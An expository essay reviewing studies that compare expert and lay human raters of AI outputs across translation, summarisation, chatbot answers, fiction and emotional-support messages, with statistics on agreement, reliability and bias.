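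The professionals had more training than the in-house group, took over twice as long, earned double the hourly wage and used a more detailed method called RATE. In RATE, raters sort errors into categories and grade their severity from 1 to 5. Grade 1, for negligible or arguable errors, accounts for 0.33 of the 1.32 extra errors the professionals marked. The two groups marked almost the same number of major errors, so the professionals' extra marks seem to have been mostly for minor faults. Part of that match may be luck, because the groups graded severity on different scales.

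Two groups can mark the same number of errors without marking the same errors. The in-house group marked 52 per cent of the errors that professionals marked, and the professionals marked 65 per cent of those that the in-house group marked. When Popov and colleagues compared in-house raters with one another, the overlap was 59 per cent, so an in-house rater agreed with a professional about as well as with another in-house rater. The campaign's raters marked only 21 per cent of the errors that professionals marked.

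A follow-up, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), removed the difference in method by giving 35 professionals and 82 lay raters the same instructions and training materials. Two other professionals marked errors, and the researchers checked how many of these each group found.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Professionals' errors found | Professionals' serious errors found |
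|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 14 minutes | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Lay raters with the same instructions | 5 minutes | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Standard WMT campaign | about a minute or less | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The lay raters trailed the professionals by 7.5 percentage points, while the campaign's raters trailed by 34.5. Of the lay raters' marks, 47.1 per cent matched a professional's, slightly more than the 44.3 per cent for the professionals themselves, so the lay raters weren't simply marking everything. Their small gap is more impressive because raters were judged against other professionals' opinions, which should favour professionals.

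The lay raters in the table saw two translations of each passage together. When they saw only one at a time, they found 31.8 per cent of the professionals' errors. Showing two translations together therefore raised the share by 7.5 points, as much as replacing the lay raters with professionals would have.

Even this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of time, because the professionals took nearly three times as long as the lay raters. The professionals may also have taken longer because they found more errors, since each one takes time to mark, grade and explain. To separate the effects of training and time, researchers would have to assign rating times at random, for example by limiting some professionals to one minute and requiring some lay raters to spend fourteen.

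I think a fluent speaker who works carefully for a few minutes judges a translation nearly as well as a professional. Training seems to help modestly. In the follow-up, it perhaps helps more with serious errors than with minor ones, though the counts of major errors in the earlier study suggest the opposite. Neither study measures how much an irrelevant cue sways either group, so the evidence concerns missed errors rather than bias.

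### Accurate machines and fluent humans

Popov and colleagues also asked the professionals to score accuracy and fluency separately, from 0 to 100. On accuracy, the specialist system Dubformer scored 83.7 and Claude 3.5 scored 82.4, both above the human translation's 80.8. On fluency, the human translation scored highest at 87.1, followed by Dubformer at 84.1 and Claude 3.5 at 78.8. These systems were from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the fluency gap.

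The comparison uses a single human translation of each text, and human translations vary in accuracy. Läubli and colleagues had found that professionals rated one human translation significantly more accurate than another that an editor had heavily polished for fluency. A finding of "more accurate than humans" may therefore partly reflect which translator was used.

The in-house lay raters and the professionals favored different translations overall, possibly because they were answering different questions. The in-house group scored Dubformer highest, followed by Claude 3.5 and the human translation, whereas the average of the professionals' two scores put the human translation narrowly first. But the in-house raters had only one scale and were told to judge mainly whether the translation preserved the meaning. Their top three were in the same order as the professionals' top three for accuracy.

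### Errors that professional translators miss or accept

Even experienced professionals miss many errors on a first reading. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators who regularly mark errors reviewed translations that they or others had already marked. When they reviewed their own marks, they deleted about a tenth of them and added new ones equal to 30 per cent of the original total for Chinese to English and 41 per cent for English to German.

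The researchers also planted false error marks on words that three earlier professionals had all left unmarked. Reviewers kept 12.8 per cent of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8 per cent for English to German. Most reviewers kept a smaller share than these averages, but one kept 78.8 per cent. A few of the planted marks may have been on real errors by chance.

Like the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions on mammograms, the translators kept some false marks, although they removed most of them. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether professionals resist such suggestions better than other people. It does show that a second reading lets experts catch what they missed but also exposes them to other people's mistakes.

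### Summaries on which the two panels had nothing in common

In translation, lay raters and professionals mostly noticed the same things, but to different degrees. The pattern is stranger in *SummEval*, a widely used dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 automatic systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

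*SummEval* (2020) reports almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the data to find out what each panel responded to. The ranges below cover the four qualities.

| | Three experts | Five crowd raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one rater and the rest of the same panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
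| Reliability of the panel's average score | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Variance explained by system | 18% to 34% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
| Variance explained by article | 5% to 23% | 11% to 16% |

Each crowd rater's scores for the summaries correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd clearly wasn't rating at random. But the crowd's average scores barely correlated with the experts' average scores (0.01 to 0.07).

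Variance explained by system measures how much of the variation in scores disappears once you know which system wrote each summary:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_s n_s(\bar{x}_s - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of one summary, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the scores, $\bar{x}_s$ is the average for system $s$, and $n_s$ is the number of summaries from that system. $\eta^2$ is zero if all 16 systems have the same average score, and one if the systems differ but each gets the same score for all its summaries.

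Even random scores would produce a small value, because the 16 systems' averages would almost never be exactly equal. With 1,600 summaries, the value expected by chance is 15/1,599, or 0.9 per cent. The crowd's scores separated the systems no better than chance. People mainly use the dataset to find out which systems write better summaries, and the crowd's scores were useless for that.

### Why high reliability hid the problem

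The usual check would have passed both panels. Reliability measures how closely a panel's average would match the average of another panel of the same kind. It rises with the number of raters according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

For coherence, a single crowd rater had a reliability of 0.49, which gives 0.83 for the average of five crowd raters. The crowd panel was therefore more reliable than the panel of three experts, whose average rating had a reliability of 0.79.

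If both panels had been measuring the same thing with these amounts of noise, their averages would have correlated at about $\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.83} = 0.81$. The actual correlation for coherence was 0.04. Noise can't explain a gap that large, and fifty more crowd raters would only have given a more precise measure of whatever the crowd was responding to.

Nobody knows what the crowd raters were responding to in common. Narayanan rules out length because it had almost no correlation with their scores. Another possibility is a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and give similar scores for everything. The crowd raters did this a little more than the experts, but their overall scores didn't match the experts' overall scores either. They responded partly to the article, perhaps because some news stories are more pleasant or easier to read about. But article and system together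 explain less than a fifth of the variation in the crowd's scores, while the panel's reliability implies that the raters shared over four-fifths of it.

The crowd's scores may have been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, and this should be checked. Such an error would produce data much like these, with strong agreement within the panel, some effect of the article and no effect of the system. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce published agreement figures, but the error would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that it happened.

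Both panels had the same instructions, but the crowd raters scored once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The experts scored twice, and could see each other's first scores the second time. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 in the second. Some of that increase probably came from correcting slips, but some may have come from anchoring on one another's scores, which would make the experts look more reliable without making them more accurate.

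Narayanan stresses that the analysis doesn't show which panel was right and shouldn't count as evidence that crowd ratings are poor. One result slightly favours the experts. When Narayanan had AI models of increasing size score the same summaries, the correlation between the models' scores and the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd's ratings stayed near zero for every model. This is weak support, because an AI judge might share the experts' biases.

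*LongEval* (2023) is a firmer test, on other summaries, because its researchers planted the errors and knew the right answers. Crowd raters with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, were right 62 per cent of the time about whether a summary contained errors, compared with 90 per cent for freelancers with professional writing experience. Agreement was 0.15 among crowd raters and 0.71 among freelancers.

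Unlike the crowd in SummEval, these crowd raters barely agreed even with one another. Such noise is easier to fix than shared error. If the raters' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of about 27 of them would match one freelancer. But the mistakes probably weren't fully independent, because independent raters with 62 per cent accuracy would show agreement of only about 0.06 if half of the summaries contained errors. The result also comes from a short qualifying test, so it can't show whether the freelancers did better because of their writing experience or because they took the job more seriously.

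### Chatbot answers with planted errors

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an early experiment on chatbots, combined planted errors with something close to a cue test. GPT-4 answered 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 versions each, and Wu and Aji edited the answers where necessary. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

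The crowd of 377 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts", who are more accurately called graduates because they had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a higher rating means a better chance of winning. If answers A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

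$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Answer | Rating from the crowd | Rating from the graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

By this formula, the long answer with major errors would have an expected score of 58 per cent against the short correct answer with the crowd as judges, and 31 per cent with the graduates as judges, counting a tie as half a win. The crowd also rated major factual errors about the same as bad grammar, while the graduates thought the factual errors were much worse.

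Specialist knowledge can't explain the difference. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who read it attentively should have noticed the errors. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowd raters had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting, but Wu and Aji don't report how long these raters took.

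Even when Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating as short correct answers (955 and 963). The crowd raters therefore hadn't simply noticed the errors and decided that other things mattered more.

The graduates were much better at catching errors, but they weren't clearly less swayed by length. The longer of the two correct answers scored 121 points higher with the crowd and 133 points higher with the graduates. Wu and Aji report that, over all decisions, the graduates showed the smallest preference for longer answers. But the graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, about 33 for each of the 12 versions, so their length bias could be smaller than the crowd's or just as large. The graduates also tended to favour whichever answer came second.

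A preference for longer answers is also not always a bias. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more useful detail than one of 50, and a reader may reasonably want that detail. Preferring the longer answer is much harder to defend when it is wrong and the shorter one is correct.

### Length and formatting in recent preference votes

Many developers now compare chatbots in arenas, websites where a user asks a question, sees two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The votes are strongly associated with style. *RSI Arena* (2026) found that the longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. In an analysis of several features together, list items (weight 0.29) and bold text (0.22) were more strongly associated with winning than length (0.17), and headings made no difference.

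*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines a much larger set, about 137,000 decisive French-language votes on 116 models. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a study that looks only at length will attribute the effects of formatting to length. After accounting for this overlap, the researchers found that bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning.

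None of this proves that style causes people to vote for worse answers, since better models may also write longer answers and format them more clearly. In *RSI Arena*, the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, so some of the 72 per cent may reflect those models' other weaknesses. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French dataset, says that stylistic bias is hard to separate from users' real preferences and that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully.

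Arena operators can statistically adjust their rankings for style. If style were purely a distraction, the adjustment should bring the rankings closer to models' results on tests with known answers. In *RSI Arena*, it barely changed the correlation between people's ratings and models' progress on benchmarks, from 0.73 to 0.72. The comparison covered only ten models, too few to settle whether style is purely a distraction. The adjustment could also remove real quality, for example if a numbered list makes instructions easier to follow.

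In *SocialArena* (2026), raters judged role-played conversations by detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51 per cent of the time, so the study seems to have avoided length bias. The researchers partly credit the criteria and the justifications, but the median difference in length between winner and loser was also only three tokens, or roughly two words, which left little room for length to influence the raters.

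These figures don't separate voters by training, so they can't show whether list formatting sways experts less than lay voters. To test this, experts and lay raters could score the accuracy of the same answer, presented either as plain paragraphs or as a list with bold headings.

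## Fiction rated by trained writers and by general readers

Researchers can check a chatbot's answer about a drug dose against the facts, but they have no comparable way to check a judgment about the quality of fiction. If trained writers and general readers prefer different passages, one group may be missing faults that the other sees, one may be biased, or the two may want different things from prose.

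### Twenty-eight writers and 516 general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two groups in a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. The 28 trained readers came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and nearly all held or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts. The 516 general readers were college graduates recruited through Prolific.

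The trained readers first wrote the human excerpts. For each one, the writer received 20 passages by a well-known author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a scene. The writer then wrote up to 450 words in that style. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were given the same prompt. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except the passage to be imitated.

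Readers saw a human and an AI excerpt of the same scene, without being told who wrote which, and chose the one they thought was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

| Readers and type of AI | Chose AI for quality | Odds ratio for quality | Chose AI for style | Agreement on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, prompted AI | 27% | 0.13 | 29% | 0.41 |
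| General, prompted AI | 57% | 1.82 | 51% | 0.08 |
| Trained, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 1.87 | 74% | 0.67 |
| General, fine-tuned AI | 70% | 5.42 | 80% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI text, and one below 1 means that they preferred the human text. Take the 5.42. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI excerpt about 70 per cent of the time, so the odds of choosing it were 70/30, or 2.33. The odds of choosing the human excerpt were 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second. If $p$ is the share of choices that went to the AI,

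$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

These odds ratios look larger than the preferences they represent because each is the square of how many times as often readers chose one text over the other. An odds ratio of 5.42 means that readers chose the AI text a little over twice as often as the human text. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that trained readers had a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over prompted AI, but when judging quality, these readers chose the human text only 2.7 times as often.

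*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 general readers and finds no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the difference is clear. The paper also reports that trained readers preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of prompted pairs, rather than 73 per cent, because it counts the majority of three readers as one vote. If three independent readers each have a 73 per cent chance of choosing the human text, the majority will choose it about 82 per cent of the time, so the higher figure doesn't reflect a stronger preference.

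GPT-4o corrected the grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned model's excerpts before anyone judged them, whereas one of the human excerpts printed in the paper misspells "fantasizing". The corrections may have raised the model's score with both groups.

General readers barely agreed with one another about individual pairs, but they weren't choosing at random, since they favoured the prompted AI text in 57 per cent of 2,850 judgments. Trained readers more often favoured the other text. Nineteen general readers and three trained readers judged each prompted pair. If the agreement figures are treated as the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the 19 general readers together and 0.68 for the three trained readers, so the two panels were about equally reliable.

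### Clichés, or the sound of a machine

Trained readers may have rejected the prompted AI text because they had the skill to notice clichés and other faults that general readers missed. Or they may have recognised the style of a chatbot and marked down sentences they would have accepted from a person, which would be a bias.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for an explanation using Pangram, software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores, while general readers were not. Pangram gave nearly all the human excerpts a score of about 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts a score of about 1, so the score shows little beyond who wrote the text. For trained readers, going from 0 to 1 gives an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style, the same as in the main comparison. The analysis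 therefore repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human text, and can't show whether they did so because they penalise AI style. The fine-tuning results don't settle this either, because fine-tuning made the text both harder to detect and less clichéd.

Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and the researchers counted only those that two of them separately accepted. The share of words in clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between Pangram scores and trained readers' choices. Three measured features of the text, including clichés, together accounted for 25.4 per cent, leaving about three-quarters of the link unexplained.

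Prejudice could explain that gap, but so could faults that a count of stock phrases misses. In an imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, GPT-4o compared a character's empty weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers singled out this simile, and both complained that the ending repeated what the passage had already made clear. They could have invented their reasons after choosing, but they are unlikely to have invented the same ones.

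The results for individual models also suggest that trained readers were judging quality rather than acting on prejudice against AI. They chose Claude's excerpts for quality 43 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19 per cent, although Pangram identified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as AI. If readers had simply penalised writing that sounded like AI, all three models would have suffered about equally, unless Claude's writing was harder for people to recognise.

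Agreement among the trained readers is further evidence that they weren't mainly sorting AI writing from human writing. If they had been, they should have agreed less once fine-tuning removed the obvious signs of AI. Instead, their agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67. At 0.67, any two of them chose the same excerpt about 84 per cent of the time, even though their choices overall split 58 to 42 between AI and human. They were evidently responding to something specific in each excerpt, though they may have been relying on the same wrong guess about who wrote it.

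Raters' guesses about who made a work may matter even when they are wrong. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training couldn't reliably identify AI-generated music, but their guesses about the composer were associated with their ratings, regardless of who had composed the piece. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that medical experts rated students' essays notably higher on several qualities when they had correctly identified the author as human, while humanities experts' scores differed little whether or not they had guessed correctly. Neither result shows that the guess caused the rating, because someone who dislikes a piece may conclude that a machine made it.

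The trained readers also wrote the human excerpts, which complicates the comparison. None of them judged their own work, but they judged work by people from similar programmes, who had probably learned to value the same things in prose. Loyalty to their peers can't fully explain their preferences, since they preferred the fine-tuned AI to excerpts by the same peers. Shared taste might explain more, because the fine-tuned models had learned from authors whom such programmes admire. To separate skill from shared taste, researchers could add human excerpts by good writers without this training, or have editors and critics judge the existing ones.

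### Switching the label

Researchers can run a cue test for bias against AI by switching the label that says who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of the styles. Participants saw Queneau's and GPT-4's versions side by side, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and chose the one that better matched the style.

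| Labels | 556 people chose GPT-4's version | 13 AI models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3, so a developer who replaced human raters with AI judges could make this bias worse. The label for the human text also named Queneau, so some of the shift among people may reflect respect for a famous writer. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with neutral labels, but tested those labels only on AI models.

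On a rough estimate, prejudice against AI could explain only part of the trained writers' choices. Correct labels lowered the share of people who chose GPT-4's version by 7.5 points compared with no labels. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers chose the prompted AI text 30 points less often than general readers did. Even if the trained writers had recognised every AI excerpt, an effect of 7.5 points would explain only a quarter of that gap.

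Trained writers might penalise AI more heavily than other people, though, because AI threatens their livelihoods. Label effects also vary a lot between studies. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters couldn't tell human from AI text without labels, but favoured text labelled human by a preference score of over 30 per cent, even when the labels were swapped.

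Most of the evidence on fiction suggests that people rate writing lower when they are told AI produced it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI-generated, and the AI label significantly lowered their assessments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes experiments with thousands of participants in which the penalty persisted across poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and human and non-human characters.

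*Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) is an exception, as it found no reliable effect of author labels on average ratings. Its 254 participants each read one short piece of fiction labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. With about 85 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Participants did estimate that a story labelled as human-written had taken about two and a half hours of work, and that one labelled as AI-written had taken far less. Those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

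Labels may matter more when readers compare texts directly. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) found that telling readers who wrote each film synopsis lowered the scores of the AI-written ones and left the human scores fairly stable. When readers believed that every synopsis came from an AI, they marked down both kinds for readability. Raters who choose between two outputs and can tell which one is from a machine are in the same position as the readers who were told who wrote each synopsis.

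These experiments measure bias in readers generally and don't establish whether training strengthens or weakens it. *Who made the paintings*, a study of AI art, lists the role of art experience among the main questions in its field. Researchers could test the effect of training for fiction by showing the fine-tuned excerpts to trained writers and general readers, with each excerpt randomly labelled as human or AI work. Pangram misclassified nearly all of these excerpts as human work, so readers would probably believe either label. If the AI label lowered trained writers' ratings more than general readers', training would be associated with a stronger bias, however good the writers were at spotting clichés.

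### What each group rewards

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to describe readers' tastes without assuming that one group was right. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. In their framework, the value of a text $x$ to reader $j$ is

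$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_f$$

where $x_f$ is the text's score on feature $f$ and $w_{jf}$ is the importance of that feature to the reader. In practice, they trained a more flexible model for each reader to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer, then recorded which features the predictions depended on.

The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

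The clusters may partly reflect the texts, because experts and lay readers judged different ones. Most of the lay readers rated film synopses by ordinary writers and a small AI model, while critics and professional writers rated material such as stories from *The New Yorker*. If all the texts in a dataset have sentences of similar length, sentence length can't help predict a reader's choices, even if the reader cares about it. The importance scores also don't distinguish between liking and disliking a feature, so a reader who prefers long sentences could get the same score as one who prefers short ones.

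Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoid the first problem because both groups explained their choices between the same excerpts. General readers often wrote that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. Marco and colleagues found a similar difference.

The instructions may have widened the split between trained and general readers, because they told readers to judge quality by coherence, fluency (defined as natural and smooth writing) and effectiveness. A general reader who chose the smoother excerpt was following them closely, but a trained reader who preferred a strange, distinctive voice could justify that choice only under "effectiveness". Some trained readers also favoured smoothness. One admitted afterwards to looking mainly for readability, and worried about having chosen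 easier writing over more unusual writing.

### Whose taste should count

One general reader objected to an imitation of David Foster Wallace because its sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so counting their length against the imitation is an error if the question is which excerpt sounds more like him. But if the question is which excerpt is better written, disliking long sentences is a common taste that training would not prove wrong.

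The two groups' results on style suggest that general readers can judge resemblance when the difference is large enough. General readers split evenly between human and prompted AI excerpts, but chose the fine-tuned AI excerpts 80 per cent of the time. They may have missed finer differences in the prompted texts, and the case for using trained readers is stronger for judging style in those texts than for judging quality.

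A developer who pools all the readers' votes on quality still has to choose how much weight to give each group. If all 22 readers of each prompted pair counted equally, the AI text would win about 53 per cent of the votes, because the 19 general readers would outnumber the 3 trained readers, who strongly preferred human writing. If the two groups had equal weight, the AI text would win 42 per cent.

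There is a good case for giving general readers' views more weight when the product is meant for them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that expert writers don't always represent book buyers. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But following popular preferences may make writing less original. Marco and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences reduced models' scores on a "Creativity Index" by about 30 per cent. A text scores higher on the index when less of it can be pieced together from snippets already on the web.

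Trained writers may also be reacting as other readers eventually would. Readers find a cliché stale only if they have seen it before, so a general reader who enjoys a phrase in one excerpt might be sick of it after a chatbot has used it a hundred times. Researchers could test this by having general readers read a chatbot's fiction for several weeks and then repeating the comparison. If their choices moved towards those of the trained writers, developers would have a reason to give trained writers more weight, even in products for the general public. If their choices stayed the same, the remaining difference would look much more like taste, and developers would have to decide which group to please.

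## Psychiatrists and lay raters judging emotional support from AI

As with fiction, nobody can look up how comforting an answer should be, but bad emotional support can do far more harm than bad fiction. A chatbot that soothes a suicidal user without pointing them to help may contribute to a death, so developers often ask clinicians to rate such answers. Whether this improves the ratings depends on how clinicians differ from lay people and how much clinicians agree with one another.

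### Generous crowds

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which someone offered support to a conversation partner with a personal problem. People wrote the supportive messages, so the study bears on AI outputs only indirectly. Crowd raters and three experts scored 21 components of the support, such as whether it validated the partner's feelings. The experts were researchers on the study who specialise in communication rather than psychiatry.

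The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two raters' scores}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

The chance figure comes from pairing one rater's scores with the other's at random. Kappa is 1 if the two raters always give the same score and 0 if they agree no better than chance. Because the gaps are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

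The median kappa across the 21 components was 0.58 between pairs of experts, but 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the figures for the individual components have a median of 0.33.) The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 components. Three of the 21 describe faults, such as dismissing the partner's feelings, and a high score on those isn't generous. So on at least 15 components, the crowd was more generous than the experts or saw more of what the scheme measures.

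Kappa can be low just because one rater scores more generously than the other. Suppose an expert gives four messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and a lay rater gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. They rank the messages identically, but their scores differ by 2 on every message, so the average squared difference is 4. The average expected by chance is 6.5, which makes kappa only 0.38.

### When generosity changes the winner

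A developer who only asks which of two messages is better would lose nothing by hiring that lay rater. If the rater adds the same bonus $g$ to both scores, it cancels:

$$(A + g) - (B + g) = A - B$$

The exception is near the top of the scale, where a generous rater may give both messages the highest score and so hide the difference between them.

If lay raters are more generous to some messages than to others, they can rank messages differently from experts. Suppose experts give 2 to a breezy message and 3 to a plain but attentive one. Lay raters who add a point to each still prefer the attentive message, by 4 to 3. But if they add two points to the breezy message and half a point to the attentive one, they prefer the breezy message, by 4 to 3.5. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score breezy messages higher.

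There is evidence for both kinds of generosity. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users apply different standards to the same text but tend to agree on which of two answers is more empathetic. This suggests that much of the difference in their scores would cancel when two answers are compared, although users who agree with each other may still disagree with experts.

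However, some of the crowd's errors in the study by Kumar and colleagues look uneven. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought the same messages validated the partner's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts split in this way. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the partner's trouble as something everyone goes through, while one crowd rater marked it as validation.

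In a more extreme case, a 2026 study called *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, some users rated a deliberately unempathetic version of an exercise-coaching chatbot as the most empathetic of three. The researchers thought its lack of empathy was obvious, and an AI model's annotations also put it significantly lower on all three aspects of empathy they measured.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd raters give supporters credit for meaning well, though they acknowledge that the crowd may have made less effort. Some of the crowd raters had up to an hour of training before judging how well supporters explored a person's feelings, but their kappa with the experts was still only 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. When the same raters judged whether a message expressed warmth or concern, however, their agreement with the experts' median score was 0.70, higher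 than the agreement between any two experts.

The people who received the support also agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On six components, their ratings of how understood or cared for they felt had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's ratings and 0.11 with the experts'. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd raters may both inflate their scores out of politeness, which would raise kappa even if they didn't really agree about the support. Still, the experts' stricter scores aren't necessarily the better guide to whether users will feel heard.

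### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts can also disagree among themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, the psychiatrists independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

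The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variation between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation, including slips and disagreements about particular answers. This version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so a stricter rater lowers it even if all the raters rank the answers the same way.

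| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Values below 0.40 are poor by a common convention. All eight factors fell below that for a single psychiatrist, with boundaries the lowest and active listening the highest.

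These figures don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists were far apart on every answer. The ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because differences between answers then make up a smaller share of the total variance in ratings. If raters' strictness and all other sources contribute a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.29 when the variance between answers is 0.2 and 0.67 when it is 1. The answers came from four capable chatbots, so they may well have been similar in quality.

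Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement in points, as the average distance between each psychiatrist's score and the mean of the three. Disagreement was 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for answers that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, although the two are near opposite ends of the list of ten categories, where a large gap is easiest to find.

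### Different ideas of a good answer

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about.

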